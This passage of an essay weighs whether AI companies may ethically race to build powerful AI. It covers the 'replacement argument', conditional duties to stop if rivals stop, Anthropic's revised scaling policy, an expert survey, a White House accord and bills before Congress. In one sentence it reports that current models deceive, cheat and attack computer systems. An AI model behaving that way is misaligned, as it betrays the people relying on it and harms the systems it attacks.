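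Neither comparison fits very well. A murderer is trying to kill Bob, while AI companies hope that nobody will die. And a surgeon normally has the patient's consent, which AI companies do not have from the public.

A closer comparison is a coach speeding down a mountain road with a drunk driver. If nobody can stop the coach, the other passengers would want a passenger who has drunk less to take the wheel. But whoever is driving must look for a way to stop, and must stop as soon as possible. Careful is in a weaker position than this passenger, because joining the race gives it the wheel only half the time and may make the other driver go faster.

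The stricter side of the debate suggested a possible exception. Building might be less clearly forbidden for a company that announced loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine, campaigned hard for governments to shut down its whole industry, and carried on only because they refused. Another participant likened this to asking for consent. It is a poor substitute, since a government's failure to pass a law doesn't mean its citizens agree to the risk, and most of the people in danger live in other countries.

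Anthropic doesn't meet this condition anyway. It has told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and it supports regulation. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. That promise goes beyond the replacement argument, under which a company should continue even with a very dangerous technology as long as its rivals are worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their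 job.

### Stopping if the others stop

The replacement argument justifies Careful in building only while Hasty keeps building. If Hasty stopped, Careful would have to stop too, because continuing would raise the risk from zero to 10%. Careful also has a strong reason to seek an agreement, since joining the race lowers the risk by 10 points, but an agreement that both companies stop would lower it by another 20.

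Theories of collective duty support both requirements. Collins argues that people who are not yet a group must take steps to become one that can act. This is hard for billions of drivers but much easier for a handful of companies whose leaders know one another. Each company has managers who can make and keep promises, so the companies could probably meet Schwenkenbecher's condition that they be able to act together knowingly.

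On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). After that, none of them could as easily say that the others would never agree. But putting the agreement into practice is harder, according to the full headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

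In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. In the first, which Anthropic committed to on its own, outside evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. The outside evaluators matter most for a conditional duty to stop if rivals stop, because a company can't act on that duty unless it can tell whether they have.

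Amodei wanted companies to slow down rather than halt, so that safety research could keep up. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn from models that deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, which the models of 2023 could not do.

### What Anthropic promises about its rivals

Anthropic once had a less conditional policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the company's safety framework specified the precautions needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. If a model became too capable for Anthropic's precautions, the company would stop training. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid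 slowing development*.

The pledge was never quite as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets out precautions that the whole industry should take but says that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is the replacement argument that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic instead makes promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

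| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
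| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the second promise, a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to be careful. The table also leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is unsafe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, which commits it to very little. It also decides for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.

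The policy also resembles the expected-value rule in that the company must publish reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models to the world justify their risks. Outside experts will review these reports, but this standard gives no weight to the objections of people who bear the risk and get little of the benefit.

### Who the experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts who should deal with 24 kinds of risk. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers, a process called the Delphi method. Over three rounds in late 2025, they rated each group's responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

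The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies about the same. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, even though the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. The experts rated each group separately, so giving governments a 5 didn't reduce the developers' rating. Unlike dividing climate damage by each emitter's share, this method doesn't make a company less responsible when others are responsible too, which fits the view of the replacement argument's critics.

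But the ratings can't show that companies do wrong by racing, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility to include how able a group is to reduce a risk, how much it contributes to that risk, and whether it ought to act. A high rating could reflect any combination of these.

The experts also considered the race itself a serious danger. On present trends, they gave competition between developers or states about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical and affordable precautions, their estimate fell to 7%. Saeri and colleagues describe the race as a collective action problem, because a company that slows down bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. They conclude that voluntary action by developers won't be enough.

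### The White House accord and Congress

The American government's main response so far is a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Basu's summary, the companies were to press ahead and police themselves. The accord is one page long and refers only vaguely to future laws.

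The accord is about how to build AI, and it leaves the companies free to keep racing. It may still make a later agreement easier, because the outside evaluators it calls for could help companies check on one another.

A law could make every American developer slow down at once, which no single company can do. In his November essay, Amodei proposes five elements for such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limits on the general pace of progress. A company that lobbies for such a law is doing part of what a conditional duty requires, even while it continues to build.

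Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law yet. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's last two elements because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

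If Congress passed such a limit, American companies could no longer defend racing by pointing to one another, but they could still point to China. Governments can make the replacement argument too, and Amodei already makes it for democracies when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Countries would then have the same conditional duties to stop if the others did and to help bring about an agreement. So far, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.
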